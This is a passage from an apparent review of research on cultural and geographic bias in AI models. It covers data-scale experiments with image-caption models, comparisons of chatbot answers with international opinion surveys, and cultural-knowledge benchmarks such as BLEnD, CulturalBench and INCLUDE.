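| Dollar Street geolocation, small | +3.4 | +4.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Dollar Street geolocation, medium | +2.4 | +1.6 | +4.4 | +5.8 |
| Dollar Street geolocation, large | +5.8 | +5.0 | +3.7 | +5.4 |
| Telugu captions, small | −0.9 | +0.9 | +2.6 | +6.6 |
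| Telugu captions, medium | 0.0 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +7.0 |
| Telugu captions, large | −0.4 | +1.3 | +4.4 | +7.8 |

On Telugu, as expected, the models started level, and the one with fresh pairs pulled ahead as the other repeated old ones. On Dollar Street, the small and large models trained with more pairs were about as far ahead at the start as at the end. A larger supply of pairs cannot explain a lead that appears before the smaller supply has run out, but chance or an unnoticed difference between the datasets might. The evidence that scale helps with rare languages is therefore considerably better than the evidence that it helps with geolocation, which accounted for most of the cultural gain.

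### What the extra data left unchanged

Several other measures in the same experiment hardly changed as the data grew. Given random ImageNet pictures and the labels "male" and "female", the models matched about 85 percent of the pictures to "male", whether they had learned from 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs. Links between gender and occupation, such as the tendency to match a picture of a woman to "secretary" rather than "manager", did not weaken. Like a cultural default, these associations depend on proportions in the data, which are the same in random samples of any size.

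As the data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street shrank from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the small model. It rose from 29.7 to 30.4 points for the medium model and barely changed for the large one, from 32.2 to 32.1. Wang and colleagues describe the disparity as improving overall. This fits GeoDE better, where the gap between the best and worst regions narrowed slightly at every model size. For the small model, however, the GeoDE gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on European pictures fell.

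The gains also did not carry over to a model that generates text. The researchers built the picture halves of their medium models into PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about pictures and writes captions. In one of two setups, the average score across tasks was 75.1 with 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion, and the other setup showed the same pattern. Results were similarly flat on a reasoning task based on MaRVL and on captions in 36 languages. The researchers trained PaliGemma further on each task before testing it, which may have hidden some differences. Still, anyone using an assistant built this way would have seen no consistent benefit from a hundredfold increase in data.

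### Counts and shares

The 100-billion-pair dataset also illustrates the difference between counts and shares. English accounted for 35.4 percent of the pages, Japanese for 8.8 percent and Spanish for 8.2 percent. Seven languages that the researchers class as low-resource (Māori, Telugu, Swahili, Filipino, Bengali, Hebrew and Hindi) together made up 0.8 percent.

Māori had the smallest share, 0.001 percent, which is 10,000 pairs in a billion and a million pairs in 100 billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, so each processed about a million Māori examples. With the small dataset, these were the same 10,000 pairs repeated a hundred times, and with the large one, they were a million different pairs used once each. At every dataset size, the models failed about 99 percent of the time to find the right Māori caption for a picture.

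Telugu made up 0.036 percent of each dataset, which meant 360,000 pairs in the smallest and 36 million in the largest. The medium model's accuracy rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percent between the two. So more pairs can help a great deal even when a language's share stays the same, provided the language is common enough. A million different Māori pairs helped a model less than 360,000 Telugu ones, probably because Telugu appeared 36 times as often in training. Mislabelled pages may also have contributed, since the researchers relied on each web page's declared language.

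Wang and colleagues then repeated pairs in the seven languages until each language made up 1 percent of the training examples, and left the rest of the mix as it was. This raises w for those languages in the weighted sum given earlier. The table shows the medium model's average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in the seven languages.

| Size of dataset | Original shares | Each language at 1% |
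|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| 10 billion pairs | 22.9% | 28.0% |
| 100 billion pairs | 25.0% | 29.9% |

With 10 billion pairs, rebalancing the data by repeating existing material added 5.1 points for the less common languages, while collecting another 90 billion pairs without rebalancing added only 2.1. Rebalancing slightly lowered average accuracy for the more common languages, from 54.6 to 54.3 percent at the largest size.

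Repetition has limits, however. Raising Māori to 1 percent of the largest dataset meant repeating each of its million Māori pairs about a thousand times, and the medium model still found the right picture for a Māori caption less than 4 percent of the time. Results for Hindi, which started from a higher share, hardly changed. The average score on the six cultural tests rose by only 0.7 points with the largest dataset and fell slightly with the two smaller ones, so rebalancing helped with languages much more than with recognizing places and objects.

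### Filters and the origin of the pictures

The same team also tested quality filters by comparing a random sample of 5 billion English pairs with two filtered datasets of the same size. One filter used OpenAI's CLIP to keep the pairs whose picture and caption matched best. The other used a classifier the team had trained on web data for the same purpose.

| Test (medium model) | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Team's classifier |
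|---|---|---|---|
| Western-oriented tests, average | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street geolocation | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter raised the average on the tests that developers usually report but lowered all three geographic scores. The classifier improved recognition of household objects but nearly halved landmark recognition. When models labelled random pictures "male" or "female", those trained on the CLIP-filtered data were 14 points from an even split, compared with 31 points for those trained on the random sample. A filter can therefore lower a model's geographic scores while improving its result on another measure of bias, and a single "diversity" score would not show both effects.

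Where the pictures come from also matters, as an experiment with Japanese data shows. In *WAON*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) took SigLIP 2, a model already trained on worldwide data, and trained it on 10 million more image-caption pairs. These came either from Japanese web pages or from English ones whose captions a language model had translated into Japanese. The team kept the filter, the number of pairs and the length of training the same, then tested recognition of 374 things associated with Japan, from Shiba Inu dogs to Tokyo Tower.

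Accuracy was 87.8 percent before the extra training. It rose to 91.6 and 90.6 percent with two collections of Japanese web data and fell to 85.7 percent with the translated English data. The original CLIP, which had almost no ability in Japanese, improved from 12.2 percent to 70.2 and 65.2 percent with the Japanese collections, but only to 40.1 percent with the translations. A typical item on the test appeared in 608 captions in one Japanese collection, 820 in the other, and 67 in the translated data.

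This is consistent with DeepMind's success with translation. Pouget and colleagues translated captions from around the world into English and kept their original pictures. The Japanese team's translated data kept the pictures from English web pages, so it added the Japanese language but little Japanese culture. Japanese is well documented, though, and original data may be harder to collect where there are few local web pages.

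Local material isn't always enough, either. In *CultureCLIP* (2025), plain fine-tuning of CLIP on a dataset built for its cultural content lowered the score on a cultural test by 17.9 percent, while a training method designed to help the model distinguish similar concepts raised it by 5.5 percent. Captions in every language also omit some things because people rarely bother to write them down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that a model trained with translated multilingual captions did worse than one trained on English captions in tests of such omitted information. The two models learned from different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding languages, but it gives no evidence that doing so supplies the missing information.

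### Few comparable experiments on language models

Most public debate about cultural bias concerns chatbots, but there is little evidence from experiments that change only the training data of the language models behind them. Nobody appears to have published a text version of the experiment that trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples and then ran cultural tests on them.

*MAPLE* (2026), the closest counterpart, describes language models trained on text from single continents and others trained on text from all continents. Some received labels recording where each text came from. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen. Models with the labels in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity on text from their own continent, and a single global model with labels could keep the regions' patterns of writing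 distinct. As with the markers that Sahu and colleagues tried, the benefit came from labelling the existing text rather than adding more. A model that predicts a region's text well may still answer questions about it incorrectly.

Other studies don't isolate the effect of diversity. *NileChat* (2025) changed too many things at once. It continued the pretraining of a model with about 3 billion parameters to adapt it to Egyptian and Moroccan users. The data combined English educational texts translated into the two dialects, machine-generated text, about 140,000 articles found by searching for local cultural concepts, and existing datasets in several languages. If the resulting model knows more about Morocco, the reason may be the articles, the translations, or simply the additional training in the dialect. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) has tighter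 controls, with equal-sized sets of fine-tuning examples in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. But it selected those sets for their linguistic structure, so the experiment tests the effect of how the text is written more than whose culture it covers.

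## Comparing models' answers with opinion surveys

Few experiments vary a language model's training text, so most evidence about models' values comes from finished products. Researchers ask a model questions from international opinion surveys and calculate which country's answers the model's answers resemble. Their main source is the World Values Survey, an academic project that interviews representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories about subjects such as religion, family, trust and democracy.

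### From a questionnaire to a distance

Researchers can leave the country out of a prompt to see which population the model resembles by default, or name one to see how well the model can reproduce that population's views on request. They can also ask the question in Turkish, for example, to test whether the language alone is enough to bring out Turkish views.

A survey records the share of people who chose each option, so researchers need comparable shares from the model. Some use the probability the model assigns to each option. Others ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Some use only a single answer, with the randomness turned off. Researchers then calculate how far the model's shares are from each country's.

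To see what such a distance can hide, suppose a survey asks whether parents should have a say in whom their children marry.

| Answer | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| Agree | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| Disagree | 40% | 20% | 97% |
| Strongly disagree | 30% | 10% | 1% |

One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the shares of a country's respondents who chose the first option, one of the first two, and one of the first three, and let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the same shares for the model. The distance is

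D = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + |F₃ − G₃|) / 3,

which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for groups at opposite ends of the scale. For Country A it is (0.09 + 0.28 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.22, and for Country B it is (0.39 + 0.68 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.39.

The model's answers are therefore closest to Country A's. Yet 60 percent of people in Country A gave an answer other than "disagree", while the model does so only 3 percent of the time. Comparing averages would hide almost all of this difference. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the average answer is 2.90 in Country A, 2.00 in Country B and 2.98 for the model.

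The best-known way of presenting such results, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, relies on averages. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel chose ten survey questions, on matters such as the importance of God, trust in other people, national pride, abortion and homosexuality. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between respondents. The first sum gives an axis from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. The second runs from traditional values to secular ones. Each country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, and a model's answers go through the same weights. The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is

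d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

The two axes together capture 39 percent of the variation in people's answers, so two populations can be close to each other on the map and still disagree about a good deal.

### Early results

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a test of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They tested one model from the AI company Anthropic, their employer, by recording the probability it gave each option. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of shares without regard to the order of the options.

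When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers were most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect. Asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

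Some of the answers had as little spread as the invented model's. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. In the survey, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it. The model resembled Americans more than most other populations, but it gave almost no weight to a view that two in five Americans held. Naming a country in the question did not restore the spread. About 31 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42 percent acceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model put 73.9 percent on "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent on "acceptable".

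In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues used the cultural map to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", and for all but GPT-3 they averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map and farthest from African and Islamic ones. The researchers then repeated the test with prompts that named each country in turn. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from those of people in four places.

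| Place | No country in the prompt | Place named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all places | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o had evidently learned enough about Jordan to answer much as Jordanians do, but its answers did not reflect this until the prompt named the country. For Finland, the model's default answers happened to coincide with Finnish values, but they moved away from those values when the prompt asked it to answer as a Finn. Being nearest to a country on the map therefore does not show that a model has learned much about that country.

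Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the Western default: the English prompts, the skewed training corpus, and the values of OpenAI's American developers. They could not separate these causes because every model came from OpenAI and every prompt was in English.

### Skill in a language and the values of its speakers

If a shortage of text in a language causes the mismatch, models that are better at the language should match its speakers' values more closely. Burkert and colleagues found that models' skill in translation rises with a language's share of Common Crawl, so a model's skill in a language roughly indicates how much text in that language it was trained on.

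Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, looked for this link in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models. They prompted each model to simulate a survey by writing the replies of, for example, ten random people, instead of asking it for an opinion directly. Another model marked each reply as for or against. They measured fit as the correlation, across topics, between the shares of simulated and real respondents in favour.

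They analysed the results with a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

fit = a + 0.62 × consistency + b × skill.

Skill is the model's average score on tests in the language, and consistency is how well its answers on the same topic agree. The regression gives each model its own starting level, a, so that several results from one model don't count as independent evidence. It estimates b, the number of interest, separately for each developer and language.

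For Gemma, b was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was 0.11 in English (p = 0.04), 0.09 in Portuguese (p = 0.10), 0.01 in Danish (p = 0.89) and −0.19 in Dutch (p = 0.004). So OpenAI's models fitted Dutch values less well as they became better at Dutch. Even Gemma's positive results may be due more to model size than to ability in each language, because larger models do better at most things. Rystrøm and colleagues concluded that fit did not reliably improve with language ability, and that consistency predicted fit better.

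The study had three models from each developer, so one unusual model could change a slope. The populations are also hard to tell apart, since most pairs of countries had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, while the best fit between any model and its target was about 0.4. Even so, five of the six models came measurably closer to American values than to Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese, which has far more speakers than either. The Portuguese result is consistent with the data explanation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single language.

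Results for newer models are similar. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions to four models in seven languages and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. When they asked the questions in English with nothing added to the prompt, the gap between each model's answers and the survey answers was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much of that gap each change to the prompt removed. Negative numbers mean the change widened the gap.

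| Model | Question in the local language | Also says the user is from the country | Asks the model to answer as someone from there | Asks how someone from there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

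Using the local language alone made the fit slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The fit improved mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

Some studies have found that prompting in the local language helps. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that reviews this literature, cites a 2024 study in which models matched Egyptian or American respondents more closely when the prompt was in their culture's main language and the model had suitable pretraining. A later comparison across 64 countries and eight languages found a modest gain. Studies may disagree because they tested different languages and models.

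Changing the language does change models' answers, whether or not it improves them. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measures how the position models treat as politically neutral shifts between 16 languages. If the shifts were cultural, languages from the same broad civilisation should shift in similar ways. The study grouped the languages by their shifts and compared the groups with a map of civilisations, repeating the analysis in 330 defensible ways. The median agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

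### Models built in other countries

Most researchers trace the Western default at least partly to the training corpus. Some evidence comes from differences within populations. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of attitudes to public health, found that models reproduced the answers of internet users, and of people in countries with high internet use, more faithfully than those of others. This fits the explanation, because people who are online write the web. But the models also did better for people with more education and higher incomes, who may resemble a model's developers and raters as well as the people who wrote its corpus.

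Models that developers elsewhere have adapted to their own languages offer a more direct test. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was farther from India on the cultural map than the United States was.

The researchers also selected 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans disagree, such as whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. They scored each model from −1 (all answers on the American side) to +1 (all answers on the Indian side). None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model closest to India on the map, scored about −0.22. Asking in Hindi produced a significant but small lean towards India in two models, which scored 0.07 and 0.04.

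| Answer | India | United States | Llama 3.1 (global) | Sarvam-M (Indian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | under 1% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 99% | 98% |
| Refused | 19% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Both models' answers are closer to the American answers than to the Indian ones, but neither model represents Americans well, since more than a third of Americans did not choose "very bad". Developers might also have good reasons to avoid an assistant that endorses military rule half the time. A model sometimes matches a population poorly because its developers chose how it should behave, and changing the corpus would not alter that choice.

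The Indian models are a weak test of a diverse corpus because at least four of the six were built from a finished global model (Llama 2, Gemma or Mistral). Their developers added Indian material, but most of the training had already been done on other data. Sarvam-M ended up farther from India on the map than the Mistral model it was built from. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian material, especially in pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model with more.

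Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared Google's Gemma 3 (United States), Bielik (Poland) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (China). They described 63 kinds of people to each model, defined by country, sex, age and education, and asked how important God would be in such a person's life on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times per description. They took the human answers from the World Values Survey, using Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the latest round. The table gives the average Wasserstein distances between the models' answers and the survey answers.

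| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland, 11 billion parameters) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States, 12 billion) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China, 4 billion) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model's answers came closest to those of its own country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3, did worst at matching Chinese respondents. The average answer in China was 2.8, and 52 percent of respondents answered 1, but Qwen3 usually answered 7 or 8. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that people who rated its answers during training preferred respectful replies about God, but did not test a version of the model from before that stage. Qwen3 was by far the smallest of the three models, and the comparison depends on one question.

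The good scores for China in the other two rows also need care. Chinese answers cluster at the low end of the scale, so a model that gives nearly everyone the same low number scores well there. American answers cluster at both ends, and no single number is close to all of them. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, Bielik answered 5 about 90 percent of the time, while 37 percent of the men surveyed answered 10. The paper also reports that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every description, including the Chinese ones. That cannot be right, because a constant answer of 7 would give a distance of about 0.47 from the Chinese population, whose average answer is 2.8, and the table gives 0.199.

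How close a country's values are to the global average also affects its score. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models asked about different countries gave similar profiles for all of them, near the middle of almost every scale. A country with middling values then appears well represented even if the model has learned nothing specific about it. The study therefore considered how far each profile departed from the global average, as well as the raw error.

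*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the cultural map test with 12 models, including four from China and the Arabic-focused AceGPT. Ten of the models could be placed on the map, all on the self-expression side. The three Chinese Qwen2.5 models scored from 1.81 to 3.38 on that axis, and their scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Nguyen and Ahmad took these results as evidence against the idea that training on a region's text brings a model closer to that region's values.

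The evidence on AceGPT is thin because it refused to answer the question on national pride and so has no valid position. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale as an illustration, the model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They also asked every question in English, even for models built for Arabic and Chinese. If those models learned local values mainly from local-language text, an English questionnaire may measure those values poorly.

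### How much the form of the question matters

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are reasonably stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*, giving five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 four-option questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but these changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (one standard deviation, or 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

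They then asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatic search for a better prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. These comparisons make the models look somewhat worse than they should, partly because national averages vary much less than individuals' answers do. An average can also take any value, while a model that gives one answer to a four-option question can move only in steps of a third of the scale.

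In another experiment, which did not use national averages, Khan and colleagues tested an earlier report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They also found unequal values when they forced the model to favour one country's lives over another's. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so the ranking of nations had appeared only because the model was forced to choose.

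Nguyen and Ahmad measured the same problem on the cultural map. They wrote the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten wordings of each. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. For each model and question, they calculated

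noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models.

A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations (42 percent), and GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. The true figures may be higher, because the test could not capture all the randomness in the commercial models.

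The ratio shows whether a questionnaire can be used to distinguish one model from another, but not whether it can be used to detect that a model's answers are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's. If every model had the same strong Western default, the spread between models would be very small and the ratio very large, even though the bias would be easy to detect.

### Which conclusions hold up

Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". People's survey answers also depend on the wording and order of the options, so pollsters vary both and average the results. Tao and colleagues did this with wording, and Agarwal and colleagues did it with order. Averaging reduces random noise, but it cannot remove a shift that every version of the prompt shares.

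The finding about which way models lean by default holds despite these objections. Durmus and colleagues found the same lean with mostly different questions, a different measure and another company's model. A shift of 2.4 units in the right direction could bring GPT-4o closer to Jordan than to Finland, but on average the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards the self-expressive and secular corner of the map. A model's exact position is much less certain. Error margins would be needed to claim that GPT-4o is closest to Finland in particular, or to rank models by how Western they are.

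The cause of the default is also still unknown. The models from India, Poland and China fail to match local values, which shows that a local developer and fluency in a local language are not enough. But these models differ from American ones in size and post-training as well as corpus, so a more varied corpus might still work. The surveys also don't establish how a model behaves in ordinary use. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's questionnaire answers may not predict what it writes in an email or a story.

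Asking a model to estimate what percentage of a population would give each answer produces steadier results than asking it for a single answer. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, cite earlier work in which such estimates correlated above 0.96 across different wordings of a prompt. They used the method to place 40 countries on the cultural map with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models generally put countries close to their latest surveyed positions.

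However, this method partly tests what a model knows about a country's opinions, rather than its own default answers. A model can accurately estimate how Jordanians would answer even if its default answers resemble those of Scandinavians. The models' knowledge also had gaps. Their placements of countries typically lagged several years behind the latest survey, showed only part of the change since about 1999, and rarely reproduced a reversal in a country's values. A web corpus mixes recent writing about a country with years of older material, so collecting more of it may not make the models' estimates more current.

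## Tests of cultural knowledge, norms and associations

To test whether a model knows how people in a country live, researchers ask it about daily life, have it judge conduct in short stories, or have it fill a blank in a sentence to see which culture's foods and names it prefers. Opinion surveys cannot show this because their questions have no correct answers. OpenAI's claim was partly about knowledge, which these tests measure more directly than surveys do.

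### Questions about everyday life

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions. Local people wrote 500 questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. In each place, usually five local people answered each question, and their answers became the answer key. Across 13 languages and two formats, the test has about 52,600 question-answer pairs.

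In the short-answer format, a model's answer counted as correct if any of the local people had given it. The table shows the average score of 16 models from 2024 or earlier.

| Place | Language of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1% |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8% |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2% |
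| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2% |

Weak language skills explain part of the gap, since models did better on Ethiopia in English than in Amharic. But models also scored lower on the less documented places in a multiple-choice version written entirely in English. GPT-4, the best model, scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although it answered in Korean both times. Reviewers found that 18 percent of its wrong answers about North Korea contained words used only in the South. When asked about food in West Java, it frequently answered *seblak*, one of the region's most famous dishes, regardless of the question.

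*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is entirely in English, which reduces the effect of language skill. Its 1,696 questions cover 45 countries and regions. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). The question writers practised on an AI system and tried to make the questions hard for it. Five people from the relevant country or region then checked each question.

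On multiple-choice questions with four options, OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6 percent, close to the 92.4 percent people scored. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses. Chiu and colleagues got 40 percent right without using the question, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, by picking the option whose numerical representation in a language model was most similar to that of the country's name. They therefore made a harder version, in which a model must correctly judge all four options as true or false to get credit for a question. On this version, o1 scored about 61 percent.

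Models did especially badly when a question had more than one correct answer. For example, Chinese people usually eat with chopsticks but also use spoons. Models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one correct answer and 20.9 percent on those with several, while people's scores differed by only 6 points. This is a form of flattening, since the models accepted the typical answer and rejected the others.

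On the harder version, representative models averaged 57.9 percent on questions about North America and 37.8 percent on those about the Middle East and West Asia. These scores are less comparable across regions than BLEnD's, because people in each place chose their own topics. Food accounted for 39 percent of the Italian questions, and religion for 24 percent of the Israeli ones.

The two tests gave conflicting results on whether local developers' models know more about their own region. On BLEnD, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba did best on questions about China in Chinese, and one from the Korean company Naver beat GPT-4 on North Korea. On CulturalBench, GPT-4o beat the Chinese models on East Asia, and it beat a model from the French company Mistral on Western Europe by 56.2 to 44.6 percent. The language of the questions may explain the difference, because a model that learned about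 Korean life from Korean text may retrieve those facts less reliably when asked in English.

Both answer keys also leave out disagreement within a country. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of five, yet the multiple-choice version treats it as the only correct one. CulturalBench dropped every question on which fewer than four of the five checkers agreed on an answer, which cut the collection from more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. This filter makes the key more reliable but removes the customs that vary most between a country's regions, classes and religions.

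### Exams, and what the newest models know

Developers also test models with exam questions, often translating English ones for use in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examines the biases this can introduce. Its test covers 42 languages and derives from MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions. A 2026 comparison of such tests classes Global MMLU's content as centred on the United States. A model's score on a Swahili translation may therefore rise because the model has become better at Swahili or learned more about America, even if it has learned nothing about Tanzania.

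*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions in 44 languages, taken from local exams in 52 countries, including school exams, professional certificates and driving tests. GPT-4o answered about 77 percent of a balanced sample correctly. History allows the fairest comparison between local and general knowledge, because many countries set exams on both their own history and the world's. GPT-4o did better on world history than on local history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu.

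Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries for the sequel, *INCLUDE-2.0*, which has results for 2026 models. They used GPT-5.5 to separate questions on widely documented facts about a place, such as a major war, from questions on facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as a folk ritual or a regional instrument. Separate groups hold the other questions, including those on mathematics and on rules that differ between countries, such as the voting age. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the two older models at the bottom for comparison.

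| Model | Widely documented facts | Local facts | Gap | Local facts, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 16.3 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 23.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.5 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 65.4 | 45.3 | 20.1 | 45.6 |

The gap between well-documented and poorly documented knowledge has not closed. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the scores of Google's model rose by 10 points on local facts and 11.5 on widely documented ones, so the gap stayed about the same. The leading commercial models have smaller gaps, though partly because they have less room to improve on the documented facts.

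Overall scores don't show this progress because the questions have become harder. GPT-4o scored 79 percent on the 2024 sample when it reasoned before answering, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7 percent on the 2026 questions, the best result of any model. But Llama 3.1-70B was tested on both sets, and its score fell from 61 to 54.5 percent. The new set has many more African languages, which most models handle poorly.

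The size of the gap also depends on how GPT-5.5 sorted the questions. Its labels matched people's about 80 percent of the time on a sample of 100. It had to judge whether English reference works cover a fact, and it may have labelled some facts local because it did not recognise them. That would make local facts look harder for models than they are.

Romanou and colleagues warn against ranking countries or languages by score, because each country's exams differ in subject and difficulty. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94 percent in Turkish and 23 percent in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia. The Oromo score is still no better than guessing, since random answers on a four-option exam would average 25 percent however hard the questions are.

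The team also looked for questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6 percent of the questions about widely documented and local facts, but 34 percent of those from Ghana and 30 percent of those from Nigeria. Most of the 23 were open models much weaker than the leading ones, which may answer some of these questions correctly. Missing knowledge is unlikely to fully explain the results. A model that lacks a fact should still guess correctly a quarter of the time, but the models did significantly worse than that on about half of these Ghanaian and Nigerian questions. Either the models had learned the same wrong answer or the answer key was wrong.

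Asking questions in their original language helped strong models but tended to hurt weaker ones. The three leading models in the table scored 6 to 12 points higher on local facts in the original language than in English. On questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics, the advantage was only 1 to 6 points. Faulty translation may explain some of the difference, since a question about Yoruba grammar may not make sense in English, but the pattern is also consistent with models retrieving a fact more easily in the language they learned it from. Most open models did better in English, presumably because they processed the original language poorly. Larger open models scored higher, but there was no reliable evidence that size narrowed the gap between English and other languages.

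### Judging conduct in a story

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can apply customs to particular situations, using 2,633 short stories set in 75 countries. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model must say whether this was acceptable. According to the test, it was not acceptable in Egypt, where guests should leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty.

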